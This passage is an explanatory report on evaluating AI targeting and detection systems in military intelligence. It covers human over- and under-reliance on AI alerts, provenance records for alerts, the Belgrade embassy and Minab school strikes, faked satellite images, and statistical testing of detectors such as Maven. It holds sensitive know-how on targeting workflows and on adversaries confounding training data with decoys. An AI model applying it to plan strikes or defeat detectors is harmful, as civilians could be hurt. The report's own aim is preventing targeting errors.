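*Black Box Warfare* (2026), a paper in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* by Israeli researchers and a colleague at Georgia Tech, tested serving military personnel with a replica of an AI system used in targeting. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), two experiments with 2,015 participants found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage.

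*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026), written by one of the study's researchers, reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI system. More detailed information removed the difference. The team found no evidence of automation bias.

This is important evidence because it comes from a large military sample and contradicts the common assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a computer recommends. But a higher approval rate is an improvement only if the additional strikes are against the right targets, which approval rates don't measure. People may also take more care in an experiment than when approving their fiftieth target of the day. Shereshevsky acknowledges that it is a single study with clear limitations.

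### When explanations help and when they mislead

Nguyen and colleagues measured whether people accepted correct alerts and not wrong ones. They divided 57 people who had experience of AI but were not serving operators into three equal groups. Each person reviewed the same 20 alerts about attacks on a drone network, of which 14 were correct and 6 were wrong. One group saw no explanations. Another used a dashboard of charts showing which features had influenced each alert and how changing those features would change the result. The third could ask a chatbot about the same evidence.

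| Average result | No explanation | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of final decisions | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Agreement with the software | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.11 |

Explanations made people more accurate overall but less likely to stand by a correct first answer when the software was wrong. People showed the least of this self-reliance when using the chatbot, although users rated it slightly more useful than the dashboard. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that fluent answers made it easier for people to accept the advice without checking the data.

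Someone who accepted all 20 alerts would have scored 0.70, which makes the accuracy figures less impressive. If participants could only accept or reject each alert, the averages imply that people without explanations accepted about 10.6 of the 14 right alerts and 4.2 of the 6 wrong ones. People with the dashboard accepted about 13.0 and 4.2, and people with the chatbot about 13.0 and 4.8. So the explanations mainly helped people accept right alerts, and all three groups accepted most of the wrong ones. The drop in self-reliance for dashboard users is harder to interpret, because it is based on at most six alerts per person, and only on those where the person had initially disagreed.

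The type of explanation can also matter. In *Evaluating the Impact of Human Explanation Strategies on Human-AI Visual Decision-Making* (2023), Morrison, Shin and colleagues asked 60 online workers to assess building damage in satellite images taken before and after disasters. The participants weren't emergency staff, but some real damage assessments do use online workers. They believed the assessments and explanations they saw came from an AI, but other people had written them.

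When the assessment was wrong, explanations that gave a cause for the damage misled people less than others, such as a count of damaged buildings. A causal argument may be easier to check, and one participant wrote that the poor reasoning had confirmed their own first answer. But when the assessment was right and the marked location was wrong, causal explanations misled people more about where the damage was, which could send a rescue team to the wrong building. Each combination of explanation and error used only one set of images and 15 people, so some of these differences may come from the images.

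*Fool Me Once?* (2024) similarly found that in medical imaging, explanations improved people's performance when their quality matched that of the advice, and harmed it when, for example, correct advice came with an inaccurate explanation. *Imperfections of XAI* (Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues, 2025), a study with 136 participants, also found that imperfect explanations affected both reliance on the AI and team performance. Testers therefore need to score the explanation separately from the alert, and include cases where only one of them is right.

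Other experiments found little effect. In *From Text to Trust*, analysis written by a language model didn't significantly change people's accuracy or their reliance on AI advice. In Hogue's *From Transparency to Agency*, 150 people tested software for finding camouflaged objects. Interactive explanations increased their engagement but didn't significantly improve their understanding, and trust rose only modestly. In *Evaluating the Impact of AI-Generated Visual Explanations on Decision-Making for Image Matching* (Wazzan, Wright and colleagues, 2025), people who knew more about AI performed better but spent less effort on the explanations, which they used mainly to verify an answer.

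People may benefit more from seeing an AI's confidence level than from seeing an explanation. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that showing confidence significantly improved how appropriately people relied on the AI's advice, while text and visual explanations did not. This benefit depends on how well the confidence levels are calibrated. Nguyen and colleagues deliberately included high-confidence wrong alerts and low-confidence correct ones so that participants couldn't judge alerts by confidence alone. An overconfident detector would make confidence a similarly unreliable guide in operational use.

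Asking analysts to record their own judgement before they see the software's label could reduce over-reliance and would give an agency the data to calculate both reliance measures. It takes time, so it suits an intelligence cell better than an earthquake warning centre. It also works only for images that someone opens. Kahn and colleagues could not measure errors of omission, in which people do nothing because the software raised no alert. An agency could test for these errors by giving analysts images of launchers that the software had missed, with the software on for half the analysts and off for the rest. If those working without it found more launchers, the lack of alerts was discouraging the others from looking.

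## Provenance: the record behind an alert

An alert with a well-calibrated score and a faithful explanation can still mislead if the image behind it is six years old or shows a different place. To catch such errors, a reader has to trace the alert back to its origins. A provenance record makes this possible by documenting the data, processing, model version and people behind the alert.

### A complete record for one alert

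Suppose software reports a missile launcher at the edge of a wood. This invented record for the alert has twelve fields that a commander might want to see before acting.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Alert | Number 4471, sent at 09:52 on 12 May |
| Sensor | Commercial satellite, optical camera, 30-centimetre pixels |
| Time of collection | 09:14 on 12 May |
| Place | Coordinates of the vehicle, accurate to 8 metres |
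| Source image | The satellite operator's image number and the file's hash |
| Processing | Terrain correction, sharpening and tiling, with software versions |
| Model | Vehicle detector, version 4.2 |
| Threshold | 0.60 |
| Result | "Launcher", score 0.83 (0.65 after calibration) |
| Human review | Analyst 17, 10:10: large vehicle confirmed, type not confirmed |
| Other sources | Radar image from 08:50 shows a metal object in the same place; site database lists a disused barracks, last checked in 2019 |
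| Amendments | 10:15: label changed to "large vehicle, possible launcher" |

A hash is a short code calculated from the contents of a file. Changing one pixel of an image changes the code, so a reader can check that the stored image is the one the model processed.

A commander who opens this record at 11:00 learns what the original message left out. The image is an hour and 46 minutes old, so a launcher driving at 50 kilometres an hour could now be almost 90 kilometres away. The radar image supports the detection, but it is even older, so it can't show that the vehicle has stayed put. An analyst reviewed the detection and could not confirm the type. The calibrated probability is 0.65, well below the 0.9 required in the earlier strike example. Nobody has checked since 2019 whether the barracks is still disused, so families could be living there. These are good reasons to ask for another image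 first.

Some fields, such as the model's version number, matter more afterwards. If engineers discover that version 4.2 mistakes pipe lorries for launchers, the agency can look up every alert that version produced. Readers can also use the version number to find the model card, which summarises how the model was built and tested.

Provenance traces where a result came from, while an explanation shows why the model gave it. An explanation such as a heat map could correctly mark the long tube on the vehicle's back even if the picture came from another country. The provenance record could also be correct in every field when the model has mistaken a lorry for a launcher.

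### An outdated record in Belgrade

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, US bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav military procurement agency. No AI was involved, but the case is unusually well documented because CIA director George Tenet explained it to Congress in the *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999).

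The CIA had the headquarters' street address but needed coordinates. An intelligence officer worked from three maps, none of which showed the building, and used a land-navigation technique that gives only an approximate position. The officer settled on a building about 300 metres from the right one. Staff then searched several databases for embassies and other protected sites nearby. The databases still had the Chinese embassy at its pre-1996 address, about four miles away, so the search found no problem.

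The CIA reviewed the target at three meetings, but nobody asked how the officer had found its location. The target package therefore contained no warning about the method, and military reviewers assumed the location was accurate. They checked the coordinates only against what a mapping analyst had entered in a database, and Tenet called this process circular.

Some CIA employees knew where the embassy was, and a 1997 report gave its correct address, but nobody had entered the address in the databases. Another officer remembered that the procurement headquarters was a block away from the chosen building. He telephoned the task force in Naples three days before the strike, and reached someone there again on the night of the strike, when the aircraft was already on its way. The senior managers who might have stopped it never heard about his doubts.

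This is the CIA's account of its own error, and China did not accept that the bombing was an accident. But the agency had little to gain by admitting that its databases were poor. Two months before the bombing, Tenet had named those databases as one of his main concerns in a secret paper, according to *Secret CIA Document Spelled Out Intelligence Failures* (Hess, 2000).

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a US strike hit a primary school beside an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps base in the southern city of Minab. It killed more than 150 people, most of them children, though the exact toll is disputed.

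The most authoritative public findings come from a United Nations fact-finding mission. The Times of Israel's *UN mission* reports that the mission concluded the United States had failed to update its targeting databases about the school and had failed to confirm that the building was a military objective. The school had been operating since 2016, behind a wall that separated it from the base. The mission interviewed 73 people about events in Iran and examined satellite images, photographs and videos. Its standard of proof was "reasonable grounds to believe", which is lower than a criminal court's. The White House dismissed the report, and the Pentagon said its own investigation was continuing. In October, officials were planning to hold back the Pentagon's findings until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past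 November midterms*.

All further detail about how the mistake happened comes from anonymous officials. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) relays CNN's sources, who said that the Pentagon's target-development platform had warned that records needed rechecking and that commanders in a hurry set the warnings aside. Analysts had reportedly updated the records for mobile and more threatening targets first and left fixed sites until later.

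According to Bloomberg's sources, as summarised in the Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, an analyst noted changes at the site in 2019. The note was stored in a different system from the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a military facility. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* identifies the databases behind the strike list as MIDB, an old one, and MARS, the AI-based system meant to replace it. If these accounts are right, the United States already had the information it needed, and a newer database would have helped only if someone had connected the note to the target's record.

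The sources also disagree about the role of AI. Some of Bloomberg's sources said that staff at US Central Command had relied too much on the Maven Smart System and expected it to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence. Palantir replied that it wasn't responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* quotes sources who blame people. These positions could be reconciled, since a platform can display a ten-year-old entry exactly as it received it, and a busy officer can assume the entry is current because it appears on a modern screen.

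Even the age of the material is unclear. CNN reported that much of the intelligence was more than ten years old. The New York Times, as cited by Bloomberg, reported that officials had relied on satellite images about seven years old that did not show the school. But a Washington Post analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) dates the school's separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016, and an outdoor play area was visible by 2017. Images from about 2019 should therefore have shown both. Perhaps the database entry and the image had different dates, or perhaps the people who looked at the image saw a compound wall and a yard, a misreading that can happen even when the image is authentic. Semafor similarly notes that reviewers who started from outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new images with old ones.

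### Measuring the quality of the record

Agencies can measure a provenance record in at least four ways.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Completeness | products with every required field filled ÷ all products |
| Entry accuracy | correct entries ÷ entries checked |
| Age of data | time of decision − time of collection |
| Reproducibility | alerts that reappear when testers rerun them ÷ alerts rerun |

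The share of complete products falls quickly as the number of fields grows. If each of twelve fields is filled 98% of the time, independently of the others, only about 78% of products are complete (0.98¹²). An agency could truthfully report that 98% of its fields are filled while more than one product in five has a gap. For 95% of products to be complete, it would need to fill each field about 99.6% of the time.

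Gaps in different fields are rarely independent in practice. Suppose each of twelve fields is blank on 2% of products. If one faulty feed blanks all twelve fields on the same products, 98% of products are complete. If no product has more than one gap, 76% are complete. Testers should therefore count complete products directly instead of multiplying field rates.

Agencies also need a rule for what counts as a filled field. "No human review" is a useful entry because it lets the reader know that nobody checked the alert. "Unknown" should count as a gap, or people will soon enter it instead of finding the information. Agencies should report gaps by field, since a missing threshold is less serious than a missing collection time.

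A complete record may still be wrong, so testers also measure entry accuracy. They take a random sample of records and compare the entries with an independent source, such as the satellite operator's log. Every database had an address filled in for the embassy, but this check would have found that all of them were wrong. If each field is filled 98% of the time and each filled entry is right 99% of the time, again independently, only about 70% of products have a full and correct record.

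The record should give the age of each input separately. If an alert relies on an image taken two hours ago and a list of protected buildings last checked six years ago, their average age is about three years, which describes neither. Age should be measured from when the information was collected, not when it was published, because a report published this morning may repeat a description from 2013.

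A sensible age limit for a record depends on how fast its subject can change. The limit may be minutes for a mobile launcher and a year for a bridge. An agency can then report the share of alerts in which any essential input was older than its limit. If its software warns about old records, as the Pentagon's reportedly did, the agency should also count how often people override the warnings and record who did so and why.

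To test reproducibility, engineers rerun the analysis with the stored image, processing steps, model version and threshold. They might require the same label, a score within 0.01 of the original and a position within one pixel. If 46 of 50 alerts meet these conditions, reproducibility is 92%. The other four may have failed because someone updated the model without changing its version number, or because the operator reprocessed the image. A wrong alert should reproduce as well as a right one, so the test shows only whether the record is enough to reproduce the result.

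### What "decision-grade" means

Companies increasingly describe their products as "decision-grade", but the term has no agreed threshold. Janes' *Decision-Grade Intelligence*, a marketing page from the defence publisher, lists six elements: AI-ready, primary-sourced, validated, contextualised, shared understanding and technology-agnostic. Most are reasonable goals, but the page sets no numerical threshold for any of them, and being technology-agnostic has no bearing on whether a report is true. Space4Climate, a British climate-data network, uses the term in *The Vital Next Step for Decision-Grade Geo-AI* (2026), but notes that the field still needs shared standards for definitions and validation. It treats verifiable provenance and openness about processing as prerequisites.

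A testable definition has to name the decision. One possibility is that a product is decision-grade for a given decision if it meets four conditions:

1. Its provenance record is complete.
2. Every input that the decision depends on is within its age limit.
3. Its calibrated probability is above the break-even probability for that decision.
4. It comes from a system whose records recently passed an audit, with, say, 99% entry accuracy and 95% reproducibility.

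The agency chooses the percentages in the last condition, and an outsider can then check whether a product passes.

If missing a launcher is ten times as bad as wasting a drone flight, sending a drone to look makes sense above a probability of 1 in 11, or about 9%. Assuming the system has passed its audit, alert 4471, at 0.65, is decision-grade for sending a drone. It isn't decision-grade for a strike, which requires at least 0.9. Even 0.95 wouldn't be enough, because a strike also depends on knowing who is in the barracks, and that entry dates from 2019. A supplier's claim that the alert is "decision-grade" can't be tested unless the supplier names the decision.

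### Rules on sourcing

Two January 2015 directives from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) set the main US rules, and ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* still lists both. The director reapproved the standards in the first directive in June 2023, according to *IC Analytic Standards*, a US government web page.

The first directive, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (number 203, 2015), requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, including the age of the information, how it was collected and whether an adversary may be trying to deceive them. They must also separate the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgements. Reviewers in the Belgrade case mistook a judgement about the location for information.

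The second directive, number 206, is ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*. Each source needs a numbered endnote with its originator, a unique identifier, its date of issue and its classification, among other details. Analysts should cite the most original source available, which makes it harder for three reports that repeat one image to be mistaken for three independent sources. They also have to say when information is much older than the document it appears in.

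These rules fit a written assessment better than an automatic alert. Directive 206 covers only the product types that agencies nominate, and it defines an analytic product as one that the issuing agency has reviewed or validated. A detection that goes straight from a model to a targeting cell may well not be covered. The required fields also omit the model version, threshold and score. According to Pangea Research, a supplementary standard from December 2024 added rules for citing AI, but its title limits it to open-source, publicly available and commercially available information.

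When analysts cite something that may disappear, such as a web page or a phone call, their agency generally has to keep a record of it for at least a year. That is short for a target database, where an entry can guide a strike a decade after someone adds it.

NATO forces, including Britain's, traditionally grade a report with a letter from A to F for the reliability of the source and a number from 1 to 6 for the credibility of the information. Grading the two separately is useful because a reliable source can pass on an unlikely story. A single reliability grade suits a trained model less well, since a detector that deserves a B over desert may deserve a D over snow. The UK Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, mainly governs how teams develop and use AI systems, not what information each alert must include.

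### NGA's machine-generated label

In 2025 NGA began adding a standard label, "machine-generated GEOINT", to intelligence products made without human involvement. In Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*, Whitworth said commanders and the president needed to know when no human was involved so that they could ask further questions. The label includes a matrix that distinguishes automated analysis of the image from automated distribution of the product. Software fills in the matrix from information in the product.

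The distinction is useful because, if only the distribution was automatic, an analyst may have studied the image for an hour. But NGA has not released the template or its full wording, so outsiders can't tell whether it also includes the age of the image or the model version.

The label "machine-generated" alone does not show how accurate a product is, since a detector with a precision of 0.95 and one with a precision of 0.08 would get the same label. The absence of a label does not make a product safer either, as people made every mistake in Belgrade. Software writes the label from the product's own data, so an error in those data may also appear in the label.

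Recipients might check labelled products more carefully, or they might see the label on every product and stop noticing it, as people do with frequent alarms. NGA could test this by comparing how often readers open the source image with and without the label.

### Faked satellite images

A provenance record also has to show that an image is real. Soon after the war with Iran began, the Tehran Times, a newspaper aligned with the Iranian state, posted "before" and "after" pictures of what it called a destroyed US radar in Qatar. Chopra (2026), in *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation*, reports that researchers traced the "after" picture to a Google Earth image of a base in Bahrain from the previous year, which someone had altered with AI. The fake, which millions of people saw, showed cars parked in exactly the same positions as in the original.

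A second fake appeared to show that US and Israeli jets had bombed the painted outline of an aircraft in Iran. Its printed coordinates were gibberish, and the news agency AFP found SynthID, an invisible watermark in images made with Google's AI. Both fakes were fairly careless. A forger who moved the cars, printed plausible coordinates and used a tool without a watermark would have been much harder to catch this way.

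Software can look for subtler traces. ESA's *Verisat.AI* describes a tool that gives an uploaded satellite image a confidence score and marks suspicious areas. A 2025 prototype detected AI-generated images with more than 95% accuracy. But if fakes are as rare as the bombs in the cargo example, most of the images it flags could be real. It also wouldn't detect a false caption on an unaltered image, such as a picture of Bahrain labelled "Qatar".

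Comparing a suspect image with an independent one works better. When pictures of a burning terminal at Niamey airport in Niger circulated, the satellite company Vantor used its own imagery to help show they were fake. This method doesn't depend on the forger making a mistake, but it requires a second image of the same place at about the right time.

An agency that controls its own satellites is less exposed to fake images than a newsroom that finds pictures on social media. The risk grows when an alert combines several sources, because a fake used as supporting evidence can make a false detection look confirmed.

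### Standards for recording and proving origin

W3C PROV, which the web's main standards body published in 2013, is a common format for recording provenance. Its three basic elements are entities (such as an image), activities (such as running a detector) and agents (people, organisations or software), and the format records the links between them. For alert 4471, the record would link the alert to the detector run that generated it, the run to the tile it used, and the tile to the satellite image it was derived from.

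A reader can follow the links back from the alert to the image. If the satellite operator withdraws an image because the satellite's clock was wrong, the agency can follow the links forward to every alert that used it. Software can also spot impossible sequences, such as a detector using an image that didn't exist yet. But PROV is only a format, so someone can still fill it with false entries.

Content credentials make later tampering with an image detectable. They follow a standard from C2PA, a coalition of technology and media companies. A camera or program calculates a hash of the image, adds statements about when and how it was made, and signs the package with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public certificate. If someone changes a pixel or a statement, the check fails.

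A valid signature proves that the holder of the key signed this file with these statements, but not that the statements are true or that nobody stole the key. A photograph of an inflatable decoy tank can carry a valid signature. A missing credential proves very little, because many real images never had one and websites often remove them. Preprocessing steps such as correction and tiling change an image's pixels, so the software has to sign each new version and link it to the previous one. Otherwise, the provenance record ends at the first step.

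Imagery standards define the fields in a record. ISO 19115, the international standard for geographic metadata, has fields for lineage, meaning a dataset's sources and processing steps, and its second part adds details of how a sensor acquired an image. NITF, a file format that US defence and intelligence agencies use, stores an image together with data such as its time, location and classification. These standards let one agency's software read another's records but, like PROV, they don't prove that an entry is right.

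A strong system would combine standard fields for the content, PROV for the links and signatures against tampering. None of these would have corrected the recorded address of the Chinese embassy. A database can hold a validly signed record of a building's use in 2013, but only a new check of the building will show that it has since become a school.

### Secrecy and delay

A full record can reveal what a satellite can see or who supplied a report. ODNI's rules therefore let analysts leave out details that would raise a product's classification, and require them to remove the sourcing from anything intended for public release. ODNI's *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (2017) forbids a version edited for wider circulation from presenting facts or judgements in a way that conflicts with the secret version.

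That rule should also apply to doubts. If an object is a "possible launcher" in the secret record, it shouldn't become a "launcher" in the version for an allied unit. The fields that matter most for safety are often the least sensitive. "Last checked in 2019" and "no human review" reveal little about a satellite. The exact time of an image might help an enemy work out the satellite's orbit, but "less than three hours old" would usually be enough for the recipient. A commander could receive these fields immediately, with the rest kept in a system that cleared staff can open.

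Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding errors. Journalists used commercial satellite images to investigate the Minab strike. By April 2026 Planet Labs, one of the largest suppliers, was withholding all its Middle East imagery from the public at the US government's request, as GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026) reports. The restriction may protect troops from an enemy who would buy the same images, but it also makes it harder to expose fakes and check what a strike hit.

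Compiling the record can also delay an alert. In a crisis, Directive 206 allows an agency to send out a product without its full sourcing and reissue it within 30 days. That may be acceptable for a warning to take shelter, but a strike can't be undone once the full sourcing arrives. Most of the record needn't cause delay, because software already has the sensor, time, model version, threshold and score when it creates the alert. Human review and the search for other sources take longer.

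How long to wait for those depends on the target. A mobile launcher may be gone in ten minutes, but a building will usually still be there the next day, so a commander loses much less by waiting for a new image and a check of who uses it. The intended targets in Belgrade and Minab were both fixed sites. Nobody can review a ShakeAlert message before it goes out, so its record is mainly useful for tracing faults afterwards, as it was with the five seismometers near Carson City.

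## Testing and accreditation before use

A test score measures how well a detector performed on images the testers chose. An agency deciding whether to use the detector needs to know how well it will perform in future, over ground that may not appear in any test image. The score predicts this only if the test resembles the conditions in which the detector will be used.

### Predicting performance from a test

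Operating conditions are the sensor settings, terrain, weather, season and target behaviour under which a system works. If testers record results separately for each condition, an agency can combine them into a forecast of the system's performance. The table gives invented results for a detector tested on 1,000 real vehicles. The last column is an agency's guess at where the vehicles will be during a winter campaign.

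| Condition | Vehicles in test | Detected | Recall | Share expected in winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open ground | 700 | 665 | 95% | 10% |
| Edge of woodland | 200 | 150 | 75% | 30% |
| Snow | 100 | 35 | 35% | 60% |
| All | 1,000 | 850 | 85% | 100% |

To get the expected recall, the agency multiplies the recall in each condition by the share of targets expected there, and adds the results:

0.10 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.75 + 0.60 × 0.35 = 0.53

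The developer could truthfully advertise a recall of 85%, but a commander who relied on that figure in the winter campaign would miss almost half the vehicles, because the same detector would be working in a different mix of conditions.

No forecast of this kind can cover a condition that is missing from the test. Conditions also interact, so a model may work in snow and with camouflage nets but fail when a white net is used on snow. Four seasons, five terrains, three sensors, two times of day and three types of camouflage make 360 combinations, which is more than most testers can test with real targets.

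The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational testing of AI-enabled systems, names combinatorial testing as one option when there are too many combinations of conditions to test them all. In a common version, testers choose combinations so that every pair of conditions occurs together at least once. In an example with 360 possible combinations, this takes at least 20. It can still miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions are present at once, such as a white net on snow in low sunlight.

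### Keeping training and test images apart

Developers usually cut large satellite images into tiles, train a model on most of them and test it on the rest. If they pick the test tiles at random, the score will be too high, because practically every test tile lies beside a training tile. If 80% of the tiles are used for training, the chance that none of a test tile's eight neighbours is among them is 0.2⁸, or about 3 in a million.

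Neighbouring tiles share the same light, soil, season and viewing angle, and often the same row of parked vehicles. If the tiles overlap, the same tank can appear in both the training and test sets. The model can then do well on the test by learning the place instead of the target. For example, if every tank at one base stands on pale concrete, a model may learn that dark shapes on pale concrete are tanks, which works on test tiles from that base but fails at a base where the tanks stand on grass.

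The remedy is to divide the data by whole regions and dates before cutting the tiles. The test data must differ in both, because the same vehicles may stand in the same places for months, and images of a new region from the same dates would share the season and perhaps the sensor. With data from five regions, developers can train on four, test on the fifth and repeat until they have tested on every region. The spread of the five scores gives a rough idea of how much the score might differ in a sixth region.

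Test images can also influence a model without being used to train it. If developers choose the threshold or the calibration curve on the test set, they have fitted part of the system to it. Repeated testing has a similar effect. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a model, each with a true precision of 85%, and measures each on 100 alerts. If the measurement errors are independent, the best version will score about 92% on average. The developer will pick that version, but its precision in service will be 85%.

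### Decoys and other hard cases

Targets should also be about as rare in the test as they will be in service, or testers should correct the results for the difference, because precision (the share of alerts that are correct) depends on how common targets are. Testers should include "hard negatives", harmless things that look like targets, because even ten thousand images of empty desert are easy to get right. For a launcher detector, hard negatives include cranes, long sheds, inflatable decoys and lorries carrying pipes.

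Hard negatives can make a detector look worse than it is if testers mix them with ordinary scenes and report one number. Suppose a detector raises false alarms on 5 of 1,000 ordinary sites (0.5%) and on 20 of 100 hard ones (20%). The combined rate is 2.3%. If only 1% of the sites in the search area are hard cases, the expected rate there is much lower:

0.99 × 0.005 + 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.007, or 0.7%

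An enemy can change that 1% with decoys. If it puts out enough to make 10% of the sites hard cases, the expected rate rises to about 2.5% with the same software. Whitworth warned in 2024 that clever adversaries would "confound" training data and models, SpaceNews reported. Reporting the two rates separately lets an agency recalculate the expected rate when it learns of new decoys.

### How large a test has to be

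Even a well-designed test is only a sample. Suppose a detector examines 300 independent scenes that contain no targets and raises no false alarm. If its true false-alarm probability were 1% per scene, it would still have about a 5% chance of such a clean run (0.99³⁰⁰). Testers can therefore rule out rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but they can't rule out a rate of, say, 0.5%. A simple rule gives the upper limit after a test with no false alarms:

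upper limit ≈ 3 ÷ number of scenes

In the earlier search for 10 launchers among 10,000 sites, the false-alarm probability would have to be about 0.0009 for half the alerts to be true. To demonstrate this, testers would need to run the system on about 3,300 empty sites without any false alarms.

Developers also risk failing this kind of test with a detector that meets the requirement. A detector that only just met it would fail 95% of the time, and even one with a false-alarm probability of 0.0001 would fail by chance more than a quarter of the time. If testers allow one false alarm, they need about 5,300 sites, but the better detector then passes about 90% of the time.

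Precision has a margin of error on both sides. One common way to calculate it is the Wilson interval. If a share *p* of *n* alerts were right, the limits at 95% confidence are:

[*p* + 1.92/*n* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + 0.96/*n*²)] ÷ (1 + 3.84/*n*)

| Alerts checked | Right | Measured precision | Plausible true precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 90% | 60% to 98% |
| 100 | 90 | 90% | 83% to 94% |
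| 1,000 | 900 | 90% | 88% to 92% |

A supplier that reports 90% precision on 100 alerts can't show that its product beats a rival's at 86%, because the margin of error is larger than the difference. Halving that margin takes roughly four times as many alerts.

These formulas assume that the alerts are independent, but alerts from one scene usually aren't. If an unusual roof causes one false alert, twenty similar roofs in the same village may cause twenty. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of alerts by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of alerts per scene and *r* is the correlation between them. For 100 alerts from ten scenes, with ten alerts each and a correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 3.7. The test then provides only as much information as about 27 independent alerts, and if it measures 90% precision, the true figure could be anywhere from 73% to 97%. Similarly,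 300 images of the same ten airfields provide much less information than images of 300 independent scenes.

Splitting results by condition makes each group smaller. In the first table, the detector found 35 of 100 vehicles in snow, so its recall is plausibly between 26% and 45%, which is precise enough to warn a commander. If it had found 6 of only 12 vehicles in snow, recall could be between 25% and 75%. Testers should decide which conditions matter most and collect enough images of those, instead of taking whatever mix the archive provides.

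### What happens when conditions change

*WILDS* (2021) is a collection of tests that measure how much a model's performance falls on new images. For one test, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues trained a model to recognise types of building and land use in satellite images taken before 2013. It was right about 60% of the time on other images from those years and 53% on images from 2016 onwards. In Africa, the worst region, it was right on only 32% of the later images. An agency that looked only at the average would have expected a small loss in every region.

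Vision models have improved greatly since then, but newer detectors still depend on what their training images cover. For example, the satellite fire model of Vanunu and colleagues lost precision when its training data came from only two months of the year.

Building-damage mapping is especially hard to test because every disaster brings new conditions. The software usually compares images from before and after a disaster and grades each building from undamaged to destroyed. A hurricane tears off roofs, which is easy to see from above, but an earthquake can crush the lower floors of a block of flats and leave the roof almost intact. A model trained on hurricane damage may therefore miss the deadliest collapses in an earthquake. Testers can check for this by holding out whole disasters, so that the training data contains no images from the test earthquake, even of undamaged streets.

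A new sensor can change the ground truth as well as the model's performance. In *Now You See It, Now You Don't* (2025), Manzini, Perali and colleagues compared satellite-based and drone-based damage grades for each of 15,814 buildings hit by Hurricanes Ian, Michael and Harvey. The two grades differed for 29% of the buildings, and the satellite grades under-reported damage by at least 20% compared with the drone grades.

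A model that reproduced the satellite grades perfectly would score 100% when tested against them but only 71% against the drone grades. The study compared only labels, and a real detector would add its own errors. Drone grades can also be wrong, since a drone flying overhead can't see a flooded ground floor. But a rescue service that uses a satellite map to decide where to send teams needs to know that the map probably understates the damage, and a test against satellite labels can't show this.

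### Maven and the human baseline

A recall of 60% could be poor or impressive, depending on how many of the same targets a trained analyst would find. Testers therefore need a human baseline from analysts who see the same images as the model and have a realistic amount of time. The ground truth should come from a source independent of analysts' judgments, such as a record of where the testers parked the vehicles. If it comes from other analysts' labels, it will contain some of the mistakes that the tested analysts also make, and they will appear more accurate than they are.

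In the best-known public comparison for Maven, reported by Bloomberg in February 2024, human analysts in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified tanks about 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven. In snow, Maven's figure fell below 30%. These numbers are nearly three years old, and NGA has presumably replaced the models behind them, but they still show why results need to be split by condition, because the average of 60% was about twice the figure for snow. Snow also hides tanks from people, so evaluators would need the analysts' score on the same snowy images to judge how much of the drop was due to the software.

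The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) has since described its models much more favourably. Its undated web page, *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, lists objectives that Maven has helped military commands with, including improving the models "to meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance". This could mean that the models already match people, or only that they are getting closer. The page gives no scores, number of images or test conditions.

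The claim is plausible, because more labelled images from varied places should help with problems like snow. Breaking Defense's *NGA slates $700M for AI data labeling; launches standard model push* (2024) reports that NGA was preparing to spend more than $700 million on such labels in 2024. But an outsider can't check the claim, and "meet or exceed" is harder to demonstrate than it sounds.

Suppose an analyst and a model judge the same 200 images. The analyst is right on 168 (84%) and the model on 160 (80%). Both are right on 144 and both are wrong on 16, so the comparison depends on the other 40, where only the analyst is right on 24 and only the model is right on 16. If the two were equally good, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 27% of the time. This test therefore can't show which is better, and an agency would need several times as many images to detect a difference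 of four percentage points reliably.

Officials have continued to report how fast the systems work and how widely they are used. In *National Security Space Programs*, Markham (2026), NGA's deputy director, told Congress that NGA Maven had more than 30,000 active users. Commands reported that it had cut the time needed to detect objects of interest by as much as 80% "in some cases". His testimony contained no figure for precision, recall or identification accuracy. Whitworth had earlier praised a cell of 20 people at Fort Bragg for using the two Maven systems to match or exceed the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. That comparison was about efficiency and doesn't show how many of either cell's targets were correct.

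Soldiers have sometimes judged the software's accuracy for themselves. A 2024 report on the corps by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, quoted in Via Satellite, found that operators "purposefully disabled algorithms when they noticed a degradation in accuracy". This is a reassuring sign that they didn't trust the software blindly, but operators can notice a rise in false alarms much more easily than a rise in misses.

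Good model scores may not lead to better decisions. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, cautions that technical measures of a system may not correlate directly with operational performance. A detector that finds 10% more vehicles won't help a team that already has more alerts than it can review. Testers can find out whether a system improves decisions only by measuring the analysts and the software together, with the usual workload and time limits.

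### NGA's accreditation scheme

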